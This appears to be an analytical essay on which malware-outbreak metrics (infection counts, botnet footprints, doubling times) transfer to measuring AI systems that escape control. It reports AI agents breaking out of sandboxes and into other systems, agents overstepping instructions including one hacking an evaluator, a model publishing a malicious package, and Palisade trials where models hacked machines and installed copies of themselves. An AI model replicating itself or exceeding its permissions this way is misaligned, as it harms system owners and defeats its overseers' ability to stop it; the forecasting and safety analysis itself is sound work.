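# Which malware outbreak metrics apply to uncontrolled AI systems, and which break down

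## Malware outbreaks, uncontrolled AI systems and the test of a transferable metric

A computer worm is software that spreads across a network by making copies of itself, with nobody having to open or install anything. Worms, and the botnets that criminals later assembled from infected machines, are the best-recorded cases of software running where nobody can fully control it. Security researchers have spent more than three decades learning to measure how many machines an outbreak has infected, how fast that number grows, and how much of the outbreak survives an attempt to shut it down. Several times in 2026, AI systems got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and people who forecast or regulate such events would like similar figures for an AI that has slipped out of its developer's control. Some of the malware measures would work for this purpose. Others would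 be close to zero for a system that nobody could stop, or high for a fairly harmless one. Distinguishing the useful measures from the misleading ones requires some terms from both fields and a test to apply to each measure.

### Worms, botnets and takedowns

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988, when the Internet had about 60,000 computers. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reconstructed the chronology, largely from mail and mailing-list posts. Administrators found the worm at Stanford by 9 p.m. Eastern time and at Berkeley about an hour later. It eventually reached thousands of machines. The worm overloaded machines by infecting them repeatedly, though it did no deliberate damage to files. Each copy was meant to check for other copies on the same machine so that one of them would quit, but about one copy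 in seven skipped the check. Copies accumulated until some machines could do nothing else. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many programs are waiting to run, reached 100 on a machine of a type that normally stayed below 10 at that hour.

Morris had no way to count his worm's infections or shut it down. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis of the reconstructed code, found that the worm sent nothing from infected machines except copies of itself. The code did contain a routine to send a tiny packet to a computer at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, which might have let him keep a tally, but a bug prevented any packet from being sent. Morris called a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that the warning took well over 24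 hours to get through. Administrators at Berkeley, Purdue, MIT and elsewhere ended the outbreak with patches they wrote and shared over the next two days.

Later malware authors mostly wanted to keep control of what they had released, so they built botnets, which are sets of infected machines that take orders from an operator. The machines fetch those orders from a command-and-control server, which may be a single computer or just an address that the operator can point at different computers. Defenders can seize that server or address. A takedown is a coordinated action, usually by police, courts and technology companies, that cuts a botnet off from its operator or removes the malware from the machines. Defenders often use a sinkhole, which is a server of their own that receives the infected machines' traffic in place of the operator. The malware may still be running on every infected machine,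 but it gets no further orders.

"Out of control" therefore covers two different situations in malware. The owners of the machines in a botnet have lost control to somebody else, whereas nobody controlled the Morris worm. Most of the data comes from botnets, but the fear about AI is closer to the Morris case, and this mismatch makes several of the metrics difficult to apply.

### Weights, harnesses and instances

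Spafford's definition of a worm requires that it "can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines". This is easy to apply to a worm because the whole program is on the infected machine. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose parts can be on different computers.

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. For the most capable models, the file is very large, and running it requires specialised chips that most office and home computers lack. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and let customers send requests. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it.

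A model's weights alone only turn text into more text. The harness is the software that lets a model run commands and use tools as an agent. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes the basic mechanism as a loop in which a program prompts the model for a next step, carries it out, and prompts again, sometimes starting a secondary loop with a clean prompt for one part of the job. Harnesses are small and spread easily. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack that installed the agent software OpenClaw on thousands of systems, with full system access and without the owners' consent. This was not an AI outbreak on thousands of machines, because OpenClaw is a harness and installing it copies no model.

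An instance is one running agent, with its own task and memory. A single copy of the weights can serve many instances at once. *The Movie We Can't Make* (Herbst, 2026) describes a test inside OpenAI in July 2026 that involved 1,200 instances of the same model, which could be counted as one AI or as 1,200. The same question came up in a milder form with the Morris worm, when several copies ran on one machine.

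### The forms an uncontrolled AI could take

An uncontrolled AI system here means one that keeps acting although no person or organisation directs it or can reliably stop it. Researchers described the possibility well before the incidents of 2026. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the evaluation group METR, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges it meets in the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later created RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting them to run on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those computers without coming back under human control.

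Not every uncontrolled system would need all four. That depends on the system's form, and there are at least four forms to distinguish.

| Form | What it copies | Where the model runs | Who could still cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on hacked machines | Weights and harness | Computers whose owners have not agreed to it | Each owner, one machine at a time |
| Weights on rented servers | Weights and harness | A cloud company's servers, under a paying account | The cloud company, if it can tell which account |
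| Agent on a hosted model | Prompts, files and harness | The model provider's servers | The model provider |
| Agents inside the developer | Possibly nothing | The developer's own servers | The developer, if it notices |

An AI model that copies its weights onto hacked machines is the closest equivalent of the Morris worm. Experiments have tested the copying step since at least 2025, including those in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). But a capable model needs hardware that few hacked machines have, whereas almost any machine with the right flaw could host a worm in 1988.

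A model can avoid the hardware problem by renting servers. Once it has its weights and some income, it does not need to break into anything, and to the cloud company it may look like any other customer who pays on time. For a model that rents, the ability to obtain money matters more than the ability to attack.

An agent on a hosted model has the least to copy. It copies its prompts, notes and harness to another computer and keeps calling a model that someone else hosts. By Spafford's definition this is hardly replication, since the copy does not work without the provider. A provider that recognises the agent can therefore stop it by closing the account. This weakness may not last, because no single company could stop an agent that can move between several providers or fall back on an open-weight model.

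Agents acting without permission inside a developer's own systems do not need to copy anything. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) treats this as a problem of personnel security, which deals with employees who abuse their access, and describes the danger as "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals". The agent's position is valuable because of the access it provides. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, while a customer service chatbot has none. An agent inside a developer's systems could in principle go on to any of the other three forms.

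### What has happened so far

After the summer of 2026, newspapers used "escaped" and "rogue" for several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) proposed four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery, and Sourbut compares it with the cybercrime and worms that defenders already deal with every day. Breaking out is when an agent leaves the restricted environment in which its developer placed it. In the ordinary sense of the words, an AI has fully escaped only if it can keep running somewhere its developer cannot reach, and it has infiltrated an organisation if it works against that organisation from a position of trust.

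Sourbut judges that the first two have already happened and that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The running example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models under test left their sandbox (the restricted testing environment) and broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The models broke out and broke in, but this does not count as an escape because, as far as anyone has shown, they were running on OpenAI's servers throughout.

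Sourbut's verdict on full escape still looked right at the end of November. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) reviewed the primary disclosures behind the year's headlines and found four kinds of event: agents that exploited a hole in their containment, a test that its organisers had wrongly connected to the internet, coding tools in which trusted software outside the sandbox ran what an agent had written inside it, and a controlled study with a honeypot (a decoy built to attract misbehaviour). None of them ended with a model at large. The verdict on insiders is more open to argument. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and AI risk, METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions in a May 2026 assessment of AI use inside frontier companies. One of those agents tried to hack METR's own infrastructure.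 These incidents count as infiltration if the term covers any unauthorised action by an agent that a company trusted with access. There is no public case under a stricter definition that requires the agent to hold such a position secretly over time.

### What a forecasting question needs

Disagreements like this one can make a forecasting question impossible to resolve. Such a question needs an event, a threshold, a date and a resolution source, which is the publication or body used to decide the answer. "Will an AI go rogue in 2026?" specifies only the date. Sourbut's article opens by saying that the rogue AI agents are here. The headline of Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* gives a cyber security expert's opposite view of the same Hugging Face incident. Two well-informed people could therefore agree on the facts and still resolve the 2026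 question in opposite ways.

A better question might be whether, by 31 December 2027, a named government institute will have confirmed in writing that an AI agent ran for at least 30 days on computers that neither its developer nor any customer had assigned to it. Somebody could check this event and threshold, but they may still be the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the open evidence gaps on loss of control, and note that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed one.

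Resolution sources are scarce. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live public dashboard of reported incidents, with charts by company, technique and means of access. It could resolve a question about how many incidents are reported. But it puts sandbox escapes, misused credentials and unauthorised actions on one timeline, so its total rises when more incidents are disclosed as well as when the danger grows. Severity ratings are an alternative to counting incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a Loss of Control Risk Schema, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. Using such a rating to resolve a question means relying on one organisation's judgement.

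Malware metrics are appealing in large part because several independent parties can often check a count of infected machines, and because people had argued over the flaws of such counts for decades before anyone wanted to apply them to AI.

### Four conditions for a metric to transfer

A metric that works on malware transfers to an uncontrolled AI system if its unit exists, an instrument can detect that unit, the metric tracks loss of control, and the system cannot easily distort the metric. These conditions are easiest to understand for a worm that scans at random, such as Code Red, which infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001. Each infected machine probes randomly chosen internet addresses and infects any vulnerable computer that answers. The metric in this case is the number of infected machines.

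The unit condition requires a definite thing to count, such that two observers with full information would arrive at the same number. The scanning worm meets this condition because a machine is either infected or not. Even the Morris worm meets it, provided one counts infected machines and ignores how many copies each was running.

The instrument condition requires that somebody can observe that unit, with an error of known size. In 1988 nobody could. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines in one of its centres and found between a third and a half of them infected, which was a good local sample but not a basis for estimating the total. For random scanners, researchers later had the network telescope, a block of unused internet addresses where they could detect scanning by monitoring incoming traffic. Legitimate traffic has no reason to go to these addresses, so a probe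 that arrives very probably comes from an infected machine.

The older, still common internet address format allows about 4.3 billion addresses. A telescope that covers one in 256 of these receives, on average, one in every 256 random probes, so the chance that it has missed a machine that has sent *n* probes is (255/256)^*n*. A machine that sends ten probes a second has sent 1,200 after two minutes, and the chance that the telescope has missed it is then about 0.9 per cent. The number of infected machines can also be estimated from the traffic alone. If 4,000 probes a second reach the telescope and each infected machine sends ten a second, there are 4,000 × 256 / 10, or roughly 102,000, infected machines.

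A metric meets the meaning condition if a higher reading goes with less control. The infection count for the scanning worm meets it, because each additional machine is running code that its owner did not install and that the worm's author cannot recall. The condition is easy to overlook when a figure resembles an outbreak count. In one of the 2026 test incidents that Miner describes, Anthropic's model Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. That is a valid infection count for the package, but it does not measure the spread of Claude, because Claude was not on any of those systems.

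The distortion condition concerns whether the system, or whoever runs it, could change the reading without changing what the reading stands for. A worm that spreads only by random probing can do little of this, because the telescope records the same probes by which the worm spreads. If it sent fewer probes, the reading would fall, but the worm would also spread more slowly. An AI agent on three rented servers has no need to probe anyone's addresses, so the telescope would record nothing even if the agent made no effort to hide.

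## Infection counts and what to count when the thing is an AI

Counting infected machines is harder than the Code Red example suggests, even for ordinary malware. Owners switch infected computers off at night or clean them, other computers become infected, and researchers usually see internet addresses rather than machines. Published estimates for a single botnet have differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Most of the errors behind such figures also affect counts of AI systems, in a new form, so it helps to know how botnet researchers dealt with them.

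### Footprint and live population

The footprint of a botnet is the number of machines that belonged to it at any time during a stated period. Its live population is the number that are infected and reachable at one moment. A small live population can produce a very large footprint if machines keep leaving and others keep replacing them. Suppose a botnet holds steady at *L* live machines, and each machine stays for *d* days on average and does not return. Then *L*/*d* machines join each day, and over *T* days

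footprint = *L* × (1 + *T*/*d*)

A botnet with 4,000 live machines and an average stay of one day has a 30-day footprint of 4,000 × 31, or 124,000 machines, even though it has not grown.

A group that included Moheeb Abu Rajab and Fabian Monrose found roughly this in 2007, when it tracked botnets that received commands through chat channels. According to *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, one part of the study, footprints could exceed 100,000 machines while live populations were normally a few thousand. The operator's server could handle only a limited number of machines at once, and machines joined and left quickly.

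The total across all the botnets also depended on what the group counted. *One Botnet to Rule Them All* (Monrose, 2007) gives 1,153,371 bots by user ID (the name a bot used in its channel) and 426,279 by IP address. Neither figure is the number of infected machines, because the same computer may have belonged to several botnets and IP addresses do not match computers one to one. The group also probed 800,000 DNS servers, which look up internet addresses for whole networks, and found traces of at least one botnet in 11 per cent of them. One infected machine can leave a trace on a server that thousands of healthy ones also use, so Monrose warns against reading this as the share of all computers that were infected.

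### Why addresses miscount machines

Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, in some cases every day, so one infected machine can appear as many. Several infected machines can also appear as one, because all the computers behind a home router or an office network normally share one public address.

The Torpig botnet shows the size of both errors because researchers had a good count of its machines as well as its addresses. For ten days in early 2009, they controlled the server that Torpig's machines contacted for orders, and each machine sent an identifier derived mainly from its hard disk. They counted 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven addresses per machine. One machine used 694 addresses. The ratio ranged from 2.9 addresses per machine in the United States to 13.4 in Germany. Germany had twice as many infected addresses as the United States,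 but fewer than half as many infected machines.

Many machines also shared addresses, which lowers the count. About 79 per cent of Torpig's machines were behind a router, proxy or similar device, and in one group 9,336 machines used only 2,753 addresses. This undercount does not reliably cancel the overcount from machines changing addresses, but a short observation window removes most of the overcount. Each Torpig machine made contact every 20 minutes, and within any hour the number of addresses was within about 1.3 per cent of the number of machines. An hourly address count was therefore a good measure of Torpig's live population, which averaged about 48,500, but the ten-day count was a very bad measure of its footprint.

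Few people who quoted the size of the Mariposa botnet in 2010 distinguished IP addresses from infected machines. The public figure was 13 million systems. Lanstein (2010), in *NSP-SEC*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, pointed out that this was the number of IP addresses that had connected to a sinkhole over more than a month. Lanstein worked at the security company FireEye and had seen about ten addresses per machine per week in three other large botnets. He guessed that Mariposa had well under a million machines, though he called this estimate unscientific. A forecasting question on whether Mariposa had infected more than a million machines would have resolved yes based on the public figure, although the correct answer was probably no.

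### Correcting for reassignment

The usual way to limit errors from address reassignment is to count over a short window, but a short window can't measure the footprint. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) presents CARDCount, a method that instead estimates how many addresses each machine is likely to have used. It needs the list of infected addresses that researchers saw over *T* days and a sample of how long devices keep an address on each provider's network. The sample comes from RIPE Atlas, a project whose measuring devices sit in volunteers' homes and report their own address every hour.

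A machine whose addresses each last *d* days has one address when the window opens and changes it about *T*/*d* times before the window closes. On average it therefore appears under 1 + *T*/*d* addresses. If researchers saw *A* addresses, then

machines = *A* / (1 + *T*/*d*) = *A* × *d*/(*d* + *T*)

This reverses the footprint formula, with addresses in place of machines. On most networks, however, some addresses last much longer than others, so CARDCount calculates *d*/(*d* + *T*) for every duration in a provider's sample, averages the results and multiplies that average by the number of infected addresses on the network. It then adds the totals for all the networks.

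Suppose seven infected addresses turn up in a week on a network that changes every address daily. One machine would appear under eight addresses, so the estimate is 7 × 1/8, or slightly less than one machine. Deutsche Telekom's network is close to this, since two-thirds of its addresses lasted 24 hours, but some customers kept theirs longer. Using the company's real durations, Böck, Levin and colleagues (2024) estimate 1.59 machines in their slides.

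The researchers could also test the method against a known count, because RIPE Atlas devices have permanent identifiers. They compared the true number of devices (about 1,800 on the 39 networks they used) with what each method estimated from addresses alone. The table gives each estimate divided by the true number, so 1.00 is perfect. For the last column, they simulated poor visibility by giving each device only a 30 per cent chance of being seen in any hour.

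| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 1 day, poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses seen | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.10 |
| Peak number active at once, added up by network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The peak count does slightly better than CARDCount when devices stay online and researchers can nearly always see them, but botnets rarely meet these conditions. Over 28 days of data on Hajime, a botnet of household devices, Böck and colleagues counted 33,496 addresses. The peak method estimated 3,521 machines and CARDCount estimated 7,269. Nobody knows the true number. The paper's figure of 51.6 per cent for the peak method's error assumes that CARDCount's estimate is correct, so it is weaker evidence than the RIPE Atlas test. The comparison also covers only 1.5 per cent of Hajime's addresses, because RIPE Atlas had too few devices on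 the other networks.

CARDCount does not correct for machines that share an address. It also undercounts short infections. If seven machines are infected for one day each during a week, it can count them as a single machine that changed its address daily. When victims turn over quickly, the result is closer to the average infected population over the window than to the footprint, so it is likely to be too low if used to resolve a question about "machines ever infected".

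### Botnets that inflate their own count

These corrections assume that the botnet is not designed to mislead observers. *RatBot* (Yan, Chen and Eidenbenz, 2010) simulated a botnet of 10,000 machines, some of which hid among false addresses. When 4,000 or 5,000 of the machines did this, an observer in some runs saw more than 100,000 addresses. Repeating the simulation with the same settings sometimes doubled the count, so an observer could not correct the count by dividing by a known factor.

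Exaggeration would have been hard to spot because honest estimates already disagreed so much. Yan and colleagues cite estimates of the Storm botnet ranging from under 40,000 machines to 50 million, and a third study that found more than 500,000 addresses. Storm did change over time, and the studies measured it at different dates, but without a true figure nobody could say how much of the gap was error. RatBot was only a simulation, and the RatBot paper suggests countermeasures. Still, the simulation shows that an address count can fail the distortion condition badly, since the botnet's apparent size rose tenfold while it still delivered its operator's commands to almost every machine.

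### The unit for an AI

Yan and colleagues also note that a compromised machine can run several instances of the same bot, and that counting each one overstates what the botnet can do. Counting machines instead fixes this minor problem for botnets, but it doesn't work for AI systems, because the number of machines may be almost useless for estimating how much AI is running.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the Anthropic team connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is about 34,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 25,000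 words. The infection count would be 15, but there is only one working AI. If each box holds a different part of the model, losing one box stops the whole model until another box takes over that part.

A model of similar size could instead run on one rented server with data-centre GPUs, the chips that run large models. Such a server answers many requests in parallel, and a reasonable round assumption is that it produces 2,000 tokens a second in total. That is about 173 million tokens a day, some 5,000 times as much as the boxes produce. If 200 instances shared the server equally, each would get 10 tokens a second and run about 25 times as fast as the single instance on the TV boxes.

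| Unit | Fifteen TV boxes | One rented GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 15 | 1 |
| Running copies of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Instances | 1 | 200 |
| Cloud accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens a day | about 34,000 | about 173 million |

Running copies of the weights are the closest equivalent to traditional malware infections, and two observers who could inspect every machine would mostly agree on the number if they ignored copies that were only stored. Many people have deliberately downloaded open-weight models, so finding the file on a computer doesn't show that the computer is infected. Not finding it is only weak evidence that the computer is clean, because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, a worm could download the weights again from a public site instead of carrying them.

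Instances correspond better to the number of tasks under way, but they come and go much faster than infected machines. A harness may start a secondary agent for a two-minute job and then close it. If five such agents are running at any moment, the footprint formula gives 5 × (1 + 720), or about 3,600 instances over a day. Like the 13 million figure for Mariposa, a headline figure of 3,600 rogue agents would be accurate only as a cumulative total. Any count of instances needs a stated time window, and for most purposes the largest number running at once is the better figure.

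Counting accounts has almost the same problems as counting IP addresses. One account at a cloud company or model provider can serve hundreds of instances, just as one public address can represent an office full of computers. An agent that opens a new account whenever a provider closes the last one will be counted several times, like a machine whose address keeps changing. The CARDCount correction can't be applied to accounts because there is no public sample of how long uncontrolled agents keep them, as RIPE Atlas provides for IP addresses.

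One could also count lineages, meaning groups of instances copied, directly or through other copies, from one original. This comes closest to the ordinary question of how many AIs are loose. A system with 200 instances would count as one escape instead of 200, and researchers already sort infections with Mirai, another botnet of household devices, into families. Lineages are harder to separate for an AI. If an agent on a hosted model hands its notes and instructions to a different company's model, its goals and memory may continue even though all of the weights change. Two well-informed observers could disagree about whether that is the same lineage, so the unit condition fails unless a question includes a rule for such cases in advance.

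### Weighting by computing power or output

A more promising replacement for the host count weights each device by what it contributes. A count of capacity adds up the computing power available to the system, in operations per second or in equivalents of some standard chip. A count of output adds up the tokens the system produces. Both counts would put the rented server far above the TV boxes, and would stay the same if the server ran 20 fast instances instead of 200 slow ones.

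Tokens are a poor unit for comparing different models, however. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a single cheap board that also controlled his house lights. It generated about 13 tokens a second, 33 times the output of Anthropic's fifteen boxes, but it was a much weaker agent. Although Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, it produced a command to switch on a nonexistent garage light.

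Counting operations removes most of this distortion. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. By this rule, Saxton's board was doing about 26 billion useful operations a second and the TV boxes about 20 billion. This assumes that the larger model used all its parameters for every token, which some designs do not. So the boxes lead 15 to 1 by devices, the board leads 33 to 1 by tokens, and they are roughly level by operations. A capacity count would also need to allow for hardware that the system controls but cannot use efficiently, such as fifteen boxes that spend most of their time waiting for one another.

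Cloud companies record which chips each account rents, and model providers record how many tokens each account uses, because they bill for them. Either kind of company could give an exact figure for an uncontrolled agent's use of its service once the company had worked out which accounts belonged to the agent. Until then nobody would have the figure, and even afterwards outsiders would depend on what the company chose to publish. Hacked household devices produce no such billing records, so researchers would have to estimate the number of infected devices of each type and multiply by what that type can run. That estimate would have all the problems of the host count.

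For a system on rented servers, then, the instrument condition holds only after somebody has found it. Distortion is less of a worry. An agent could lower its output by waiting or raise it by writing nonsense, but it cannot easily hide rented chips from the company renting them out unless it spreads them across accounts nobody has linked to it.

Weighted counts do least well on the meaning condition. If the same model keeps doing the same kind of thing, a rise from one server to fifty is plainly bad, and a weighted count would register it. Comparing counts between different systems is much less informative, partly because ability does not rise smoothly with computing power. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them, while the larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence in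 simplified tests. One copy of a model that can complete the sequence might be more of a problem than a thousand copies of a model that all fail at the same step.

An AI system's access matters at least as much as its computing power. An agent inside an AI developer might need only a few hundred tokens of commands to copy out the weights of a leading model. A rented server that spent its 173 million tokens a day writing spam would be an expensive nuisance. Any weighting by chips or tokens would rank the server above the more dangerous agent, so a forecasting question should use computing power to measure scale and something else to measure danger.

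### Where host counts still work

Host counts are still worth keeping for an AI that spreads by infection. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more. Hosts with suitable GPUs supply its computing power, so the amount of AI running should rise with the number of such hosts. The number of infected machines would again be a fair summary of the outbreak, as it was for Code Red.

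Even where the hosts are too weak for that, their number measures how much work it will take to clean up, which their computing power does not. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI spread across household devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central point of control. Somebody has to clean, block or replace each device, and a slow TV box takes about as much effort as a fast one. For estimating this work, the boxes count as fifteen and the rented server counts as one, because a single company can switch it off.

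A host count for an AI should separate machines that run some part of the model from machines that hold only the harness. Otherwise the OpenClaw attack would look like the largest AI outbreak so far. The count should also correct for the difference between IP addresses and machines, as botnet researchers learned to do, because TV boxes mostly sit behind home routers, on the kind of connection that distorted earlier counts. Fifteen infected boxes in one house would normally appear as a single address. If the boxes were in fifteen separate German homes, they would appear as about 200 addresses after ten days, at the reassignment rate seen for Torpig-infected machines in 2009.

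## Spread rates and doubling times

A host count can be wrong by a large factor and still give the right growth rate if the error stays constant. Suppose an observer sees seven addresses for every infected machine. If the hourly count rises from 7,000 addresses to 14,000 between noon and one o'clock, the number of infected machines has still doubled in an hour. Doubling time, the time it takes for the number of infected machines or running copies to double, is therefore one of the more reliable malware metrics. Defenders can also use it to estimate roughly how long they have. Experiments in 2026 produced success rates and copying times for AI models that copy themselves. These imply doubling times from about two hours to several weeks, depending mostly on how easily the model finds somewhere to put the next copy.

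### The epidemic model

Researchers usually model a worm like an infectious disease in a population that mixes at random. Let *N* be the number of machines with the flaw that the worm uses, and *I* the number it has infected so far. Let *β* be the number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect per hour at the start, when nearly all the vulnerable ones are still clean. Later, many of the worm's attempts hit machines that already have it, and only a share 1 − *I*/*N* of them produce a new infection. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

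d*I*/d*t* = *β* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*)

At the start, *I*/*N* is close to zero and growth is exponential, so *I* is proportional to e^(*βt*). The number has doubled once e^(*βt*) equals 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *β* ≈ 0.69 / *β*

A worm with a *β* of 2 per hour doubles about every 21 minutes at first, then slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. New infections peak at *βN*/4 per hour, when half the vulnerable machines are infected, and the total levels off towards *N*. The doubling time describes only the early part of this curve, so a worm that doubles every minute can still infect few machines if few are vulnerable.

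For a worm that scans at random, *β* depends on the number of vulnerable machines, *N*, as well as on the worm's code. If each infected machine probes *s* of the 4.3 billion possible addresses an hour, then *β* = *s* × *N* / 4.3 billion. Patching half the vulnerable machines in advance therefore halves the number the worm can infect and doubles its doubling time.

### Code Red, Slammer and Mirai

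Code Red infected 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. In *Code-Red*, posted to a security mailing list that night, Staniford (2001) offered a mathematical model of the outbreak. He called it "late night, hasty math" and asked for more complete data. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver later derived a model from measurements of the worm's spread. The fitted *β* is about 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes. Another widely quoted doubling time for Code Red is 37 minutes.

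The peak infection rate gives a rough check on the two figures. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula *βN*/4 predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute if the doubling time was 23 minutes, and about 1,700 if it was 37. The measured peak was between the two, at a little over 2,000. So the doubling time of one of the best-recorded worms is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, and forecasters shouldn't expect more precision for an AI.

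| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | What limited its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 to 37 minutes | 359,000 in under 14 hours | Waiting for replies to its probes |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes | Network bandwidth |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes | 65,000 in 20 hours, about 600,000 at its peak | Slow devices, then the supply of vulnerable ones |

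Each copy of Code Red ran about a hundred attempts in parallel but spent most of its time waiting, because most internet addresses never answer and each attempt had to time out before another could take its place. The fitted *β* implies only about six probes a second from each machine. The worm went dormant later in July and became active again on 1 August with the same code but a *β* of about 0.7. Owners had patched enough machines in the meantime to cut the number still vulnerable to about 40 per cent of its earlier level, and the doubling time rose from 23 minutes to about an hour.

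The whole Slammer worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine sent out these packets as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Its doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies about 4,700 probes a second from each machine. The model predicts that, at that rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones in less than three minutes. It took about ten minutes because the probes filled up parts of the network and the copies competed for the remaining bandwidth.

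Mirai spread among cameras, home routers and similar devices with weak passwords. These devices are slow, and guessing passwords takes many attempts, so Mirai doubled much less often than Code Red had fifteen years earlier. Its *N*, the number of devices it could infect, grew as other criminals got hold of the code and added ways into devices that the original could not infect. The standard model treats *N* as fixed. The botnet peaked about four months after it first appeared. An AI model that works out new ways into devices by itself might increase *N* without human operators.

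### The Palisade experiments

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the most complete measurements so far of an AI model copying itself by breaking into other computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,000 trials. In a typical trial, an agent ran on one machine and could reach a second, which had suitable GPUs and a web application with one deliberate, easy flaw. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of the model and its harness. The agent had no help finding the flaw or deciding how to move and set up the model. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

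The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The table shows results for the first of Palisade's four targets.

| Model | Trials | Refused | Took full control of target | Installed a working copy | Success without refusals | Success in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
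| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

The headline rates leave out trials in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, because a different prompt often got round the refusal. Whether a spread rate should leave them out depends on what happens after a refusal. If the copy gets another try a minute later, refusals barely slow the spread. If nobody is there to prompt it again, that copy has stopped spreading, and the lower rate in the last column is the right one. GPT-5.4 also reached 33 per cent with refusals excluded, but only 15 per cent with them included, because it refused more than half the time.

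Most of the models were held back by the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 trials but copied the weights across in only eight, and only two of those copies worked. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was no better at breaking in. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent entirely because it was better at moving and setting up the model afterwards. The break-in results are weak evidence about real networks, because Palisade made that step easy. Palisade notes that the targets had none of the layers of defence that a real server would have, and that real web applications rarely store login details for the whole machine where an intruder can find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, described such test environments as "like soft jelly" and expected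 much less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

For a system to keep spreading, its copies must also make copies. Palisade rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian one. The model broke into the American machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The three hops, each using a different flaw, took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment. This run shows how long a chain takes when every hop succeeds, but not how often that happens. If each hop had a 33 per cent chance and only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. In separate trials with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was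 19 per cent for the first hop, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, again without refusals.

### From success rates to doubling times

Suppose every running copy makes one attempt per cycle of *c* hours, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + *p* in each cycle, and

doubling time = *c* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*)

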